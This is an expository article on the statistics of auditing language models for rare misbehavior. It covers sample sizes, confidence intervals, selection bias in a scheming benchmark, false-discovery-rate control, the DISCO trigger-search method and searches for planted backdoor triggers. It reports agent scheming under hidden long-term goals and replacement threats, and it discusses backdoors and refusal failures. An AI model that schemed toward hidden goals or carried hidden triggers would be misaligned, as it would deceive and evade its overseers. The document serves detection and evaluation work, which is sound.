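The approximation is called the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain when they are unreliable, gives the exact formula for language models, with limits of 31% after 8 runs and 4.6% after 64. For larger experiments, the limits are:

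| Runs with no cases | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that never schemes in 100 runs could therefore still have a scheming rate of 3%, the same as the one exception in the Hopman study. At that rate, a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day could have about 300 cases daily.

These limits assume independent runs, so they may not hold when an evaluator repeats a few tasks many times. Suppose an agent always schemes in 3% of tasks and never in the others. If an evaluator runs ten tasks ten times each, there is a 74% chance that none of the 100 runs will show scheming. With 100 different tasks run once each, that chance falls to 5%.

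Failures can concentrate in this way. Kher and colleagues tested how often GPT-4o mini refuses each of 100 harmful requests. It refused 95 of them more than 95% of the time, but they estimate a 90% probability that it refuses at least one of the other five less than 2% of the time.

### Telling 1% from 3%

To detect a trigger, the experimenter has to compare two rates. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates p and q, the usual formula is

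runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

For rates of 1% and 3%, this is

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765.

A trigger that triples the rate takes many more runs to detect when the behavior is rare:

| Baseline rate | Rate with the trigger | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 1% | 3% | about 765 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |

Each tenfold drop in the rates requires roughly ten times as many runs, because the comparison depends on the number of cases observed, and almost all runs contain none. Fisher's exact test is more conservative than the approximation behind this formula and requires about 100 more runs per condition to distinguish 1% from 3%.

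With 100 runs per condition and no scheming in the baseline, the agent must scheme in at least six runs with the trigger for the p-value from Fisher's test to fall below 0.05. Even if the agent never schemes without the trigger, the trigger must raise the rate of scheming to about 8% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Measuring a rare rate precisely is harder still. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the standard error as a fraction of the rate itself:

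√[(1 − p) / (n × p)].

To estimate a behavior's rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate, an experimenter needs about 9,900 runs if the rate is 1% and about 100 billion if it is one in a billion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that count is about 3 to 16 failures per 100,000, so even with this many runs, the upper bound is more than four times the lower bound.

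### Intervals for very small counts

The formula √(s(1 − s)/n) gives a standard error of zero when there are no cases. The 95% interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the experiment had proved that the behavior never happens. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend several alternatives for small experiments. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation when there are enough data.) For 100 runs, the 95% intervals are:

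| Cases | Normal approximation | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.02% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The exact interval for zero cases ends at 3.6% instead of 3.0% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.

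The exact interval contains every rate that a pair of one-sided binomial tests would not reject. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. The Bayesian interval here uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely.

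Bowyer and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 observations and true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The approximation does far worse when the behavior is rare. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of experiments with 100 runs will have no cases, and the interval will miss the true rate in all of those.

To compare two rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many pairs of rates from the two posterior distributions and subtracting one from the other. With no cases in 100 baseline runs and three in 100 runs with a trigger, this gives a 94% probability that the trigger raises the rate. The result looks stronger than Fisher's p-value of 0.25, partly because the uniform priors treat the two rates as unrelated and rule out their being equal. A mixture prior, like the one in the earlier search for a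 planted trigger, would allow the rates to be equal.

The prior also affects the estimated rate. After no cases in 100 runs, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of about 1%, which would be ten times too high if the true rate were 0.1%. When cases are this rare, the upper limit is more informative than the mean.

### Sending runs to the uncertain prompts

An evaluator can save runs by giving some tasks more runs than others. If an agent has completed one task in all of its first 20 runs and a second task in about half of its first 20, the evaluator will probably learn less from one more run of the first task than from one more run of the second.

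Kher and colleagues turned this idea into a sequential method for estimating how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. After each run, the method updates the posterior for that prompt's success rate and calculates g, the probability that the rate is below the threshold. The uncertainty about the total count is the sum of g × (1 − g) over all prompts. The next run goes to the prompt with the largest expected reduction in this sum.

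Tests on four benchmarks compared the method with cycling through the prompts in order. The method needed 43 to 44% fewer runs on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and GAIA (questions that require web searches). On MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models, it needed fewer than half as many runs.

The method saved no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was 95%. By the rule for zero cases, it takes 59 refusals in a row to establish that a model refuses a request more than 95% of the time. Nearly every request needed this many runs, so there were few easy prompts to take runs from. With thresholds of 80% or lower, about a dozen refusals are enough for most requests, and the method saved 54 to 84% of runs.

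The sequential method's measured advantage depends on the reference used to calculate error. Kher and colleagues first compared each estimate with the posterior after all the stored runs. On the two agent benchmarks, after an average of ten runs per prompt, cycling through the prompts produced an error at least three times as large as the sequential method's. When the reference was a simple count of prompts above the threshold, cycling's errors were only 2 to 11% larger than the sequential method's. They attribute the smaller difference mainly to noise in the count, which relied on 20 runs per prompt.

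If a trigger experiment chooses prompts separately for its two conditions, it may run a prompt more often in one condition than in the other, and this imbalance may account for some of the measured effect. Kher and colleagues propose a joint rule that always runs the same prompt in both conditions. In a simulated comparison of two systems with 50 prompts and only 25 runs each, this rule identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts.

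The JailbreakBench result is a reason for caution about using the method to study scheming. If an agent almost never schemes in any scenario, there is little difference between scenarios for the method to exploit. The method should help more when scheming is common in a few scenarios and the evaluator doesn't yet know which.

### Scenarios selected because a model schemed

Another way to save runs is to discard scenarios in which no tested model schemes. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) used this approach to build a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Language models wrote scenarios that gave an agent an ordinary task, tools, a conflicting long-term goal and a light hint to pursue that goal. Four models then attempted each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if a judge found scheming in at least one of the four attempts.

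They then varied four factors: whether the prompt stated the long-term goal, whether it threatened replacement for failure, how detailed a hint it gave, and how much oversight it described. They tested seven setups instead of all 36 combinations, so they can't estimate most of the possible interactions.

With everything turned off, the models schemed in 22 to 32% of scenarios. Adding the long-term goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81%, while adding the threat alone raised it by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The baseline rates are much higher than the near-zero rates in the Hopman study, and the selection of scenarios probably explains much of the gap.

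Keeping only the scenarios in which at least one of four models schemes raises the average rate of scheming. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios, and every model schemes 2% of the time in half of them and 40% of the time in the other half, for an average of 21%. The chance that at least one of the four models schemes is about 8% in the first group and 87% in the second. Selection therefore keeps about 39 scenarios from the first group and 435 from the second, and the average rate among them is 37%. New runs on the same scenarios would not lower this rate, because the benchmark consists mostly of scenarios that encourage scheming.

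Ruan and colleagues checked this by testing Qwen3-32B on a random sample of 50 scenarios from before the selection:

| Setup | Selected scenarios | Unselected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22% to 32% (range across models) | 0% |
| Long-term goal | 79.1% | 50.0% |
| Long-term goal and light hint | 98.9% | 93.1% |

The published percentages are consistent with 46 usable runs in each of the first two setups. If the true rate with nothing added were 22%, the chance of seeing no cases in 46 runs would be about 1 in 90,000, so selection clearly raised the baseline. A true rate of up to about 6% is still consistent with zero cases in 46 runs.

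The comparison between setups was more robust. Adding the goal raised the rate by 47 to 57 points in the selected scenarios and by 50 points in the unselected ones. The latter increase, from 0 to 23 of 46 cases, is far too large to be chance, even with the scenario as the unit of analysis. The effect of the threat is much less certain. In the unselected scenarios, it added one case without the goal and three with it, and McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.25 for either change.

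Selection can still distort comparisons in several ways, including when researchers reuse the runs that determined the selection. Suppose a hint has no effect and every model schemes in 30% of runs with or without it. If researchers select scenarios using runs with the hint, about 39% of those runs in the selected scenarios will show scheming, compared with 30% of runs without the hint. The hint will therefore appear to add 9 percentage points. Running both conditions again in the selected scenarios would remove this error.

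The way the scenarios were selected also affects comparisons between models. Three of the five models in the main experiment were used to select the scenarios, while Qwen3-8B and o1 were not. The selection favors scenarios that happen to trigger the behavior in those three, so their rates may look too high relative to the other two.

New runs of the benchmark can't show what happens in the scenarios the researchers discarded. If no model schemed in a scenario when given a goal and a light hint, one might still scheme there in response to a different trigger or an untested combination of features. A benchmark whose scenarios were selected with one trigger is therefore poorly suited to finding others.

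The cleanest remedy is to draw fresh scenarios from the same generator and keep all the valid ones, whatever the models do in them. If that takes too many runs, researchers can keep every scenario in which a model schemed plus a random tenth of the rest, counting each scenario in that tenth ten times in the averages. Running the models again on the kept scenarios then gives an unbiased rate for the original pool while concentrating on the scenarios where scheming is most likely. Ruan and colleagues warn that their rates don't estimate how often agents scheme in ordinary use.

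The SchemeArena paper prints an example scenario in which the version meant to contain no hint still includes a request to add the hidden feature. If other scenarios have this flaw, some of the apparent scheming in their no-hint versions was the agent following instructions.

In a comparison with human labels, the judge caught every case of scheming (100% recall), and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. These three figures can all be correct only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, including the 17% that people considered innocent, so they give no evidence that it can recognize innocent behavior. The unselected scenarios give some evidence, because a judge that often raised false alarms would not have reported zero cases in 46 runs. But even a small false alarm rate would matter a great deal for rare behavior. If an agent schemes in 1% of runs and the judge wrongly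 flags 2% of innocent ones, about two thirds of the flagged runs will be false alarms.

### Rewording tests of misalignment

Even if the scenarios are a fair sample, the results may depend on their exact wording. In a five-day project in 2026, a small group of researchers used GPT-4o mini to write 26 variations of the prompts in three tests of misaligned behavior, which measured dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. The variations ranged from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing, and the group ran them on 14 models.

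The researchers found no clear trend for more capable models to be less sensitive to wording, or for deeper changes to have larger effects than superficial ones, although they had expected both. A rewording that made one model look worse on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on another model or test.

The design could not have distinguished real inconsistency from noise in most cases. The honesty and persuasion tests each used only two original prompts, with 20 runs of each original and 4 runs of each variation, so a model's score for one variation came from eight runs. For a behavior that occurs about half the time, the standard error of the difference from the original is about 19 points, even if the two prompts represent the whole test. Many scores were close to 0% or 100%, but even if none of the eight runs shows the behavior, the true rate could still be as high as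 31%.

The group also tested whether rewording the prompt changed the scores, in either direction, by more than repeating the original prompt did. On the sycophancy test, it did for almost all the models, but the results on the other two tests were less clear. This is a sensible way to look for effects that cancel out in an average, but only if both sides of the comparison use the same number of runs. Scores from four runs vary more than scores from 20, so an unequal comparison would make rewordings that have no effect look influential.

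Presenting a request as hypothetical had a more consistent effect. It increased sycophancy, most of all in the less capable models, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The researchers worried that they were cherry-picking this result, with good reason. Their 26 variations, 14 models and 3 tests allow 1,092 separate comparisons, and about 55 of these would be significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. A follow-up could test the hypothetical framing alone on a few hundred new prompts, with the runs that the original design used for the other 25 variations.

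## Automated search for triggers with a controlled error rate

A small project on rewording can produce a thousand comparisons, and an automated search can produce many more. In such a search, one language model repeatedly proposes a pattern in another model's behavior, writes prompts to test it and reads the answers. If the search runs long enough, some patterns will look convincing by chance alone. In 2026, Google DeepMind published DISCO ("Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes"), a search method that limits the expected share of false patterns among those it reports.

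### How often older search methods were wrong

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, began by measuring the reliability of five existing methods:

- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behavior.
- Uniform probing spreads prompts evenly over a fixed list of categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but runs each prompt several times.
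- Adaptive red teaming writes adversarial and unusual prompts, using earlier answers to choose the next ones.
- The investigator agent, adapted from the AuditBench study, logs every prompt and answer and uses the log to plan each round.

None of these methods includes a statistical test.

The experiments covered five tasks. The two text tasks were to find dishes that get a shorter recipe in English than in French, and topics that lead a model to make contested claims without hedging. In the three image tasks, the searching model looked for prompts that made an image model draw orange cats without being asked to, prompts that made it draw right-handed people without being asked to, and patterns that the image model could or couldn't complete symmetrically.

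Nobody has a list of the true patterns in these models, so Madras and colleagues tested every reported pattern again with 100 new prompts and counted it as a true discovery if the new p-value was 0.05 or less. A real but small effect can fail this test, so they mainly estimated the share of false discoveries by doubling the share of patterns with new p-values above 0.5. They doubled it because a false pattern's new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so only about half of the false patterns will have p-values above 0.5.

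They describe the resulting rates as roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The averages were:

| Method | False discoveries, text tasks | False discoveries, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% |

Some of the false patterns sounded plausible. For example, the investigator agent reported that an OpenAI image model completed fewer than 90% of half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model completed 95 out of 100 in the new sample.

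### The false discovery rate

The false discovery proportion of a search is the number of false discoveries divided by the total number of discoveries, or zero if the search makes no discoveries. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the whole search.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or BH, keeps this rate below a chosen level q. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

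p-value at rank k ≤ k × q / m.

The discoveries are the k smallest p-values. Suppose an experimenter tests ten words with q = 10%. The six smallest p-values are below, with the thresholds for BH and for Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 10%:

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
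| 3 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

The largest rank that meets its BH threshold is 4, so BH identifies four triggers. These include the third word, even though it misses its own threshold. Holm's method stops at the third word and identifies two.

BH works by comparing the number of words on the list with the number expected by chance. If none of the ten words had an effect, an average of 10 × 0.036 = 0.36 of them would have a p-value of 0.036 or less. The list has four words in that range, so about 0.36/4 = 9% of them should be false positives. By the same reasoning, the risk is about 4% for the first two words and 14% for the next two.

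Gong and Wen (2026) used BH in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, a study of how automatic prompt edits relate to accuracy. Of their 60 comparisons, 11 had p-values below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant under BH at 5%. Redundant information in the prompt was associated with lower accuracy on step-by-step problems, and prompts that encourage self-monitoring were associated with higher accuracy.

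BH makes sense when the result is a list of candidates for further tests, because a few false candidates only add the runs needed to reject them. Family-wise control is better when a single false positive would do damage, such as when a company publicly accuses a competitor of writing insecure code for certain customers. Readers also can't infer much about a single item on the list from a 10% false discovery rate. If a search finds 18 obvious patterns and two surprising ones, both surprising ones could be false and the list would still be within the 10% rate.

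Another weakness of BH is that its standard guarantee requires independent p-values or a particular kind of positive dependence, as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) explains. In an automated search, the results of one test influence which tests come next, so the dependence could take almost any form. The searching model may also add runs to a promising hypothesis and test it again, which raises the error rate with ordinary p-values. If an experimenter tests a harmless word after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

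### Evidence as winnings from a bet

DISCO avoids both problems by using e-values. For example, if a gambler starts with $1 and bets that a word is a trigger, at odds that are fair if it isn't, the gambler's money after the bet is an e-value. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the word isn't a trigger. If the word isn't a trigger, the gambler can therefore end up with $20 or more at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed $1.

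One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where the experimenter chooses κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 in advance. The average of this formula over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. At κ = 0.5 it becomes 0.5/√p:

| p-value | E at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 16 |

A smaller κ is a more aggressive bet. At κ = 0.2, a p-value of 0.01 gives about 8 instead of 5, but a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.35 instead of 0.7.

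The gambler can stake all the winnings on a fresh batch of runs, so the e-values from successive batches multiply. Two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25. The product is still a valid e-value, even if the experimenter decides after each batch whether to continue, because each new bet is fair regardless of earlier results. The product of two p-values, however, is not a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.3 multiply to 0.09, but two tests of a harmless word give a product that small about 31% of the time.

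### The eBH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. Their procedure, eBH, sorts the e-values of K hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k for which

e-value at rank k ≥ K / (q × k).

The k largest e-values are the discoveries. This is the same as applying the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to 1/E, according to *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022).

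The proof starts from the eBH threshold. If eBH makes k discoveries, each has an e-value E of at least K/(q × k), so 1/k is at most q × E/K. Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most q/K times the sum of the e-values of all the harmless words. There are at most K harmless words, and the e-value of each is at most 1 on average, so the average proportion is at most q. The average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related, so the guarantee holds for any dependence between the tests.

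With 120 hypotheses and q = 10%, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 120/0.1 = 1,200. If ten hypotheses succeed together, each needs only 120. These are demanding thresholds for a single batch but much less so for several. At κ = 0.5, if every batch gave the same p-value, that p-value would have to be about:

| Batches | A lone discovery | Ten discoveries together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000002 | 0.00002 |
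| 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Splitting the runs into batches lets the search start with a small batch for every hypothesis and run more only when the first result is promising. It doesn't reduce the total evidence needed. Three batches that each have a p-value of 0.002 would have a p-value of about 0.0000004 if the experimenter tested them together.

Suppose the baseline rate of some behavior is known to be 20%, and a word raises it to 50%. In a typical batch of 30 runs, the behavior then appears 15 times, which gives a p-value of 0.0002 and an e-value of 33. Two such batches give a combined e-value of about 1,080, which easily passes the threshold for ten discoveries but falls just short of the threshold for a single discovery. A third typical batch brings it past that threshold too. If the word raises the rate only to 30%, a typical batch gives an e-value of 1.4, and three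 give a combined e-value of less than 3.

Protecting against unknown dependence makes discoveries harder. Where BH applies, a lone discovery among 120 hypotheses only needs a p-value of 0.0008 or less. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that eBH's false discovery rate is often far below its target, which reduces its power.

### Searching on one half and confirming on the other

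A simpler way to control errors is to divide the budget of model runs in two. The experimenter searches freely with the first half, writes down a list of candidate triggers, and tests them on new runs from the second half. The correction for multiple tests only has to count the candidates on the list, regardless of how the search chose them. If the search narrows 10,000 words to 20, the Bonferroni threshold for the second half is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 instead of 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005.

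Madras and colleagues did this with the five older methods, using eBH at 10% for the second half. False discoveries on the text tasks fell to 2% or less for every method, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. Some true patterns probably disappeared because the search had only half the budget, and others because the second half was too small to confirm them.

On the image tasks, the rates fell to between 7 and 19%, so they did not always meet the 10% target. The proof that the error rate is controlled assumes valid tests, but Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test the same way each time.

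Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used the same kind of split to find differences between two versions of a model. One language model read pairs of answers and described how the versions differed. A second model used that description to tell the versions apart on new prompts, and the researchers applied BH at 5% to decide which descriptions passed. They put all the answers to each prompt in the same half, so that a pattern found in one answer couldn't be confirmed using near-copies of it in the other half.

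For a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 passed on the same prompts, but about 10 of 50 passed on fact-completion prompts about people and other subjects. The method cost about nine cents per hypothesis.

A description can pass this test without being right. In a trial with planted differences, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a model to adopt a certain persona. Nearly all the descriptions passed, but only about 65% of the prompt categories produced one that matched the planted persona. The others mostly described related but less specific traits. BH controlled how often a description was useless for telling the models apart, but not how often it misidentified the difference.

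### How DISCO works

Splitting the budget means that the runs in the first half contribute no evidence to the final test. DISCO instead fixes each hypothesis and its test before the first relevant run, so every run counts. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. A language model chooses an earlier hypothesis to test further or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, its direction and the rate expected under the null hypothesis. These can't change later.
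3. A separate model call writes a batch of 20 to 50 prompts. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier prompts for it, but no answers.
4. The target model answers the prompts, and a program or another model labels the answers.
5. DISCO calculates a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's running total.
6. If the total reaches 50, or the hypothesis has had three batches, DISCO freezes it and never tests it again. In the main experiments it also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99.

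When the search ends, eBH selects the discoveries. Its proof assumes that K, the number of hypotheses, is fixed, but nobody knows in advance how many a search will reach. The standard solution is to set K to the largest possible number. With a budget of 900 runs and batches of 30, K is 30, and a lone discovery at a 10% false discovery rate needs an e-value of at least 300. If the search runs several batches on each promising idea and tests only 12 hypotheses, the threshold is still 300, though using the actual number would lower it to 120.

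Setting K to the number of hypotheses actually tested would be unsafe, because luck can influence that number. If a harmless hypothesis gets a high e-value by chance, the searching model may spend more batches on it and test fewer others. K would then be small, and the threshold low, just when a false positive was most likely.

DISCO weakens this connection by binning the evidence. The main version shows the model that chooses hypotheses only whether the evidence for each one is weak, moderate or strong, not the exact total or the answers. Once we know a hypothesis's history of bins, its exact total gives no further information about how many other hypotheses the search tested. DISCO can then use simulations to work out how large the totals of harmless hypotheses tend to be within each bin.

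The guarantee for a search with two bins, below and above the freezing level, is

false discovery rate ≤ q × A + M × H.

A is the average total of a harmless hypothesis that hasn't reached the freezing level, taken at whichever permitted number of batches makes it largest. H is the probability that a harmless hypothesis reaches that level, and M is the largest possible number of hypotheses. With q = 5%, κ = 0.5, a freezing level of 200, up to three batches and M = 30, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a freezing level of 50, A falls to 0.75 but H rises to 0.0026, and the bound rises to about 12%. The experimenter can compensate by running eBH with a smaller q.

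The main experiments used a version of the guarantee that DISCO calculates after the search. It limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no harmless hypothesis reached the freezing level, a condition that holds with an average probability of about 97%. Allowing for the other 3%, the overall limit is about 13%.

These guarantees also assume that the p-values of harmless hypotheses follow a known distribution and that each answer depends only on its own prompt. The first assumption can fail if the prompts in a batch are too similar. If a model writes 30 recipe requests that are variations on three dishes, a test that treats them as independent will produce too many small p-values, and the e-values of harmless hypotheses will average more than 1. The second assumption fails if the provider updates the model during the search.

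### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues gave every method the same budget. They also tested eBH with K fixed at its maximum, and a simple rule that reports any hypothesis as soon as its e-value passes 10. The rule limits the error rate of each separate test but makes no promise about the list. The averages were:

| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | False discoveries, text | False discoveries, images |
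|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |
| eBH with K fixed | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
| Simple rule | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Investigator agent alone | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |

DISCO made about 65% more true discoveries than the version with a fixed K, which is the clearest evidence that adapting K helps. Hiding the answers from the searching model doesn't seem to have hurt performance. On the text tasks, the version with bins made 8.9 true discoveries, compared with 5.3 for a version that had access to everything but used a looser guarantee.

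The comparison with the older methods is less fair because their lists of hypotheses had a maximum length. Most averaged about 7.5 hypotheses, so they could not have matched DISCO's 13 true discoveries on the handedness task.

The simple rule did as well as DISCO overall and made almost no false discoveries, probably because many of the hypotheses that reached testing were true. In a simulation where true patterns were rare, the rule failed to control the false discovery rate. It would do badly in a vocabulary search. At κ = 0.5, an e-value of 10 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0025, so about 250 of 100,000 harmless words would pass on the first batch alone.

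Many of the discoveries are also not trigger effects. On the hedging task, a hypothesis was true if more than 33% of the model's answers on a topic contained no hedging words. If half of a model's answers on every topic contained none, every topic would count as a discovery, even though the topic had no effect. Other hypotheses compared two kinds of prompt. For example, DISCO found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image drew more orange cats when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one.

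### The cost of searching a vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and any of them could be a trigger. Correcting for so many tests requires surprisingly little extra testing of each word.

Suppose a trigger raises misbehavior from 20% to 40%, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it. The earlier formula for the number of runs still applies, with 1.96 replaced by the number of standard errors that the Bonferroni threshold requires. If one baseline of the same size serves all the words, the search needs:

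| Words | Standard errors required | Runs per word | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | about 80 | 160 |
| 120 | 3.53 | about 190 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.57 | about 290 | 2.9 million |
| 100,000 | 5.03 | about 340 | 34 million |

Testing 100,000 words instead of 120 requires only 1.8 times as many runs per word. The probability of a large deviation falls so quickly with its size that a slightly higher threshold makes false positives hundreds of times rarer. The total number of runs rises about 1,500-fold, almost entirely because there are 833 times as many words.

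The same is true of eBH, where the e-value required for a lone discovery at q = 10% rises from 1,200 to 1,000,000. But e-values from successive batches multiply, so the number of batches needed depends on the logarithm of this threshold. If each batch multiplies the total by the same amount, the search needs ln(1,000,000)/ln(1,200) = 13.8/7.1 ≈ 1.9 times as many batches per trigger.

The experimenter can therefore save runs by dropping most words early. Suppose the experimenter runs each of the 100,000 words 20 times and keeps those with at least seven cases of misbehavior. This keeps 75% of the triggers and about 9% of the harmless words. Testing the remaining words, roughly 8,700, with 290 new runs each brings the total to about 4.5 million runs. The two stages together detect 60% of the triggers. A search that gave every word the same number of runs would need about 28 million to detect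 as many. The first stage uses nearly half of the 4.5 million runs, and no correction for multiple testing can remove the need for it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used early stopping in a search for details that sway a model's decisions about job, loan and university applications without appearing in its stated reasoning. A language model proposed the details, such as an applicant's religion, and wrote versions of each application with and without each detail. The test started with 200 applications and roughly doubled the number at each stage. It dropped a detail if the chance of eventually reaching significance fell below 1%, and it could also end early with a positive result if the detail met a very strict threshold. Early stopping saved about a third of the runs. The saving was probably smaller than in the vocabulary example because most effects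 were only 2 to 6 percentage points and took many applications to detect.

DISCO's published settings would not suit a search through a whole vocabulary. With 100,000 words and the freezing level of 200 from the earlier example, about six harmless words would reach that level by chance, making the guarantee worthless. The experimenter would have to raise the level into the millions. A freezing level of 50 could easily leave a single trigger unreported because, without further adjustments, eBH at 10% accepts an e-value of 50 only if at least a fifth of all the hypotheses have e-values that high.

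### Confounds and triggers that nobody proposes

Error control limits how often a search reports noise as a pattern, but it can't identify the cause of the pattern. Prompts about gentle cats may describe warm living rooms more often than prompts about aggressive cats do. If the living room makes the cats orange, the pattern will keep passing tests on new prompts, because those prompts will contain living rooms too. The experimenter needs matched prompts that differ only in the cat's temperament.

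Arcuschin and colleagues tried to catch such problems before testing. A language model compared the two versions of each application and removed 42% of the candidate details because the versions also differed in some other way. The check agreed with human ratings to within one point in 80% of cases, so it probably missed some confounds. It may also have removed some details that affect decisions.

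A search also can't find a trigger it never tests. In DISCO and the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model supplies the hypotheses, and it tends to propose plausible patterns. This works well for natural biases. In five repetitions of one search, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English four times. But a developer who plants a trigger can choose a meaningless string that no model would propose.

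Testing every token would catch a planted trigger only if it is a single token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs. By the same calculation as before, each pair would need about 590 runs, less than twice as many as a single token, but testing all the pairs would take about 3 trillion runs.
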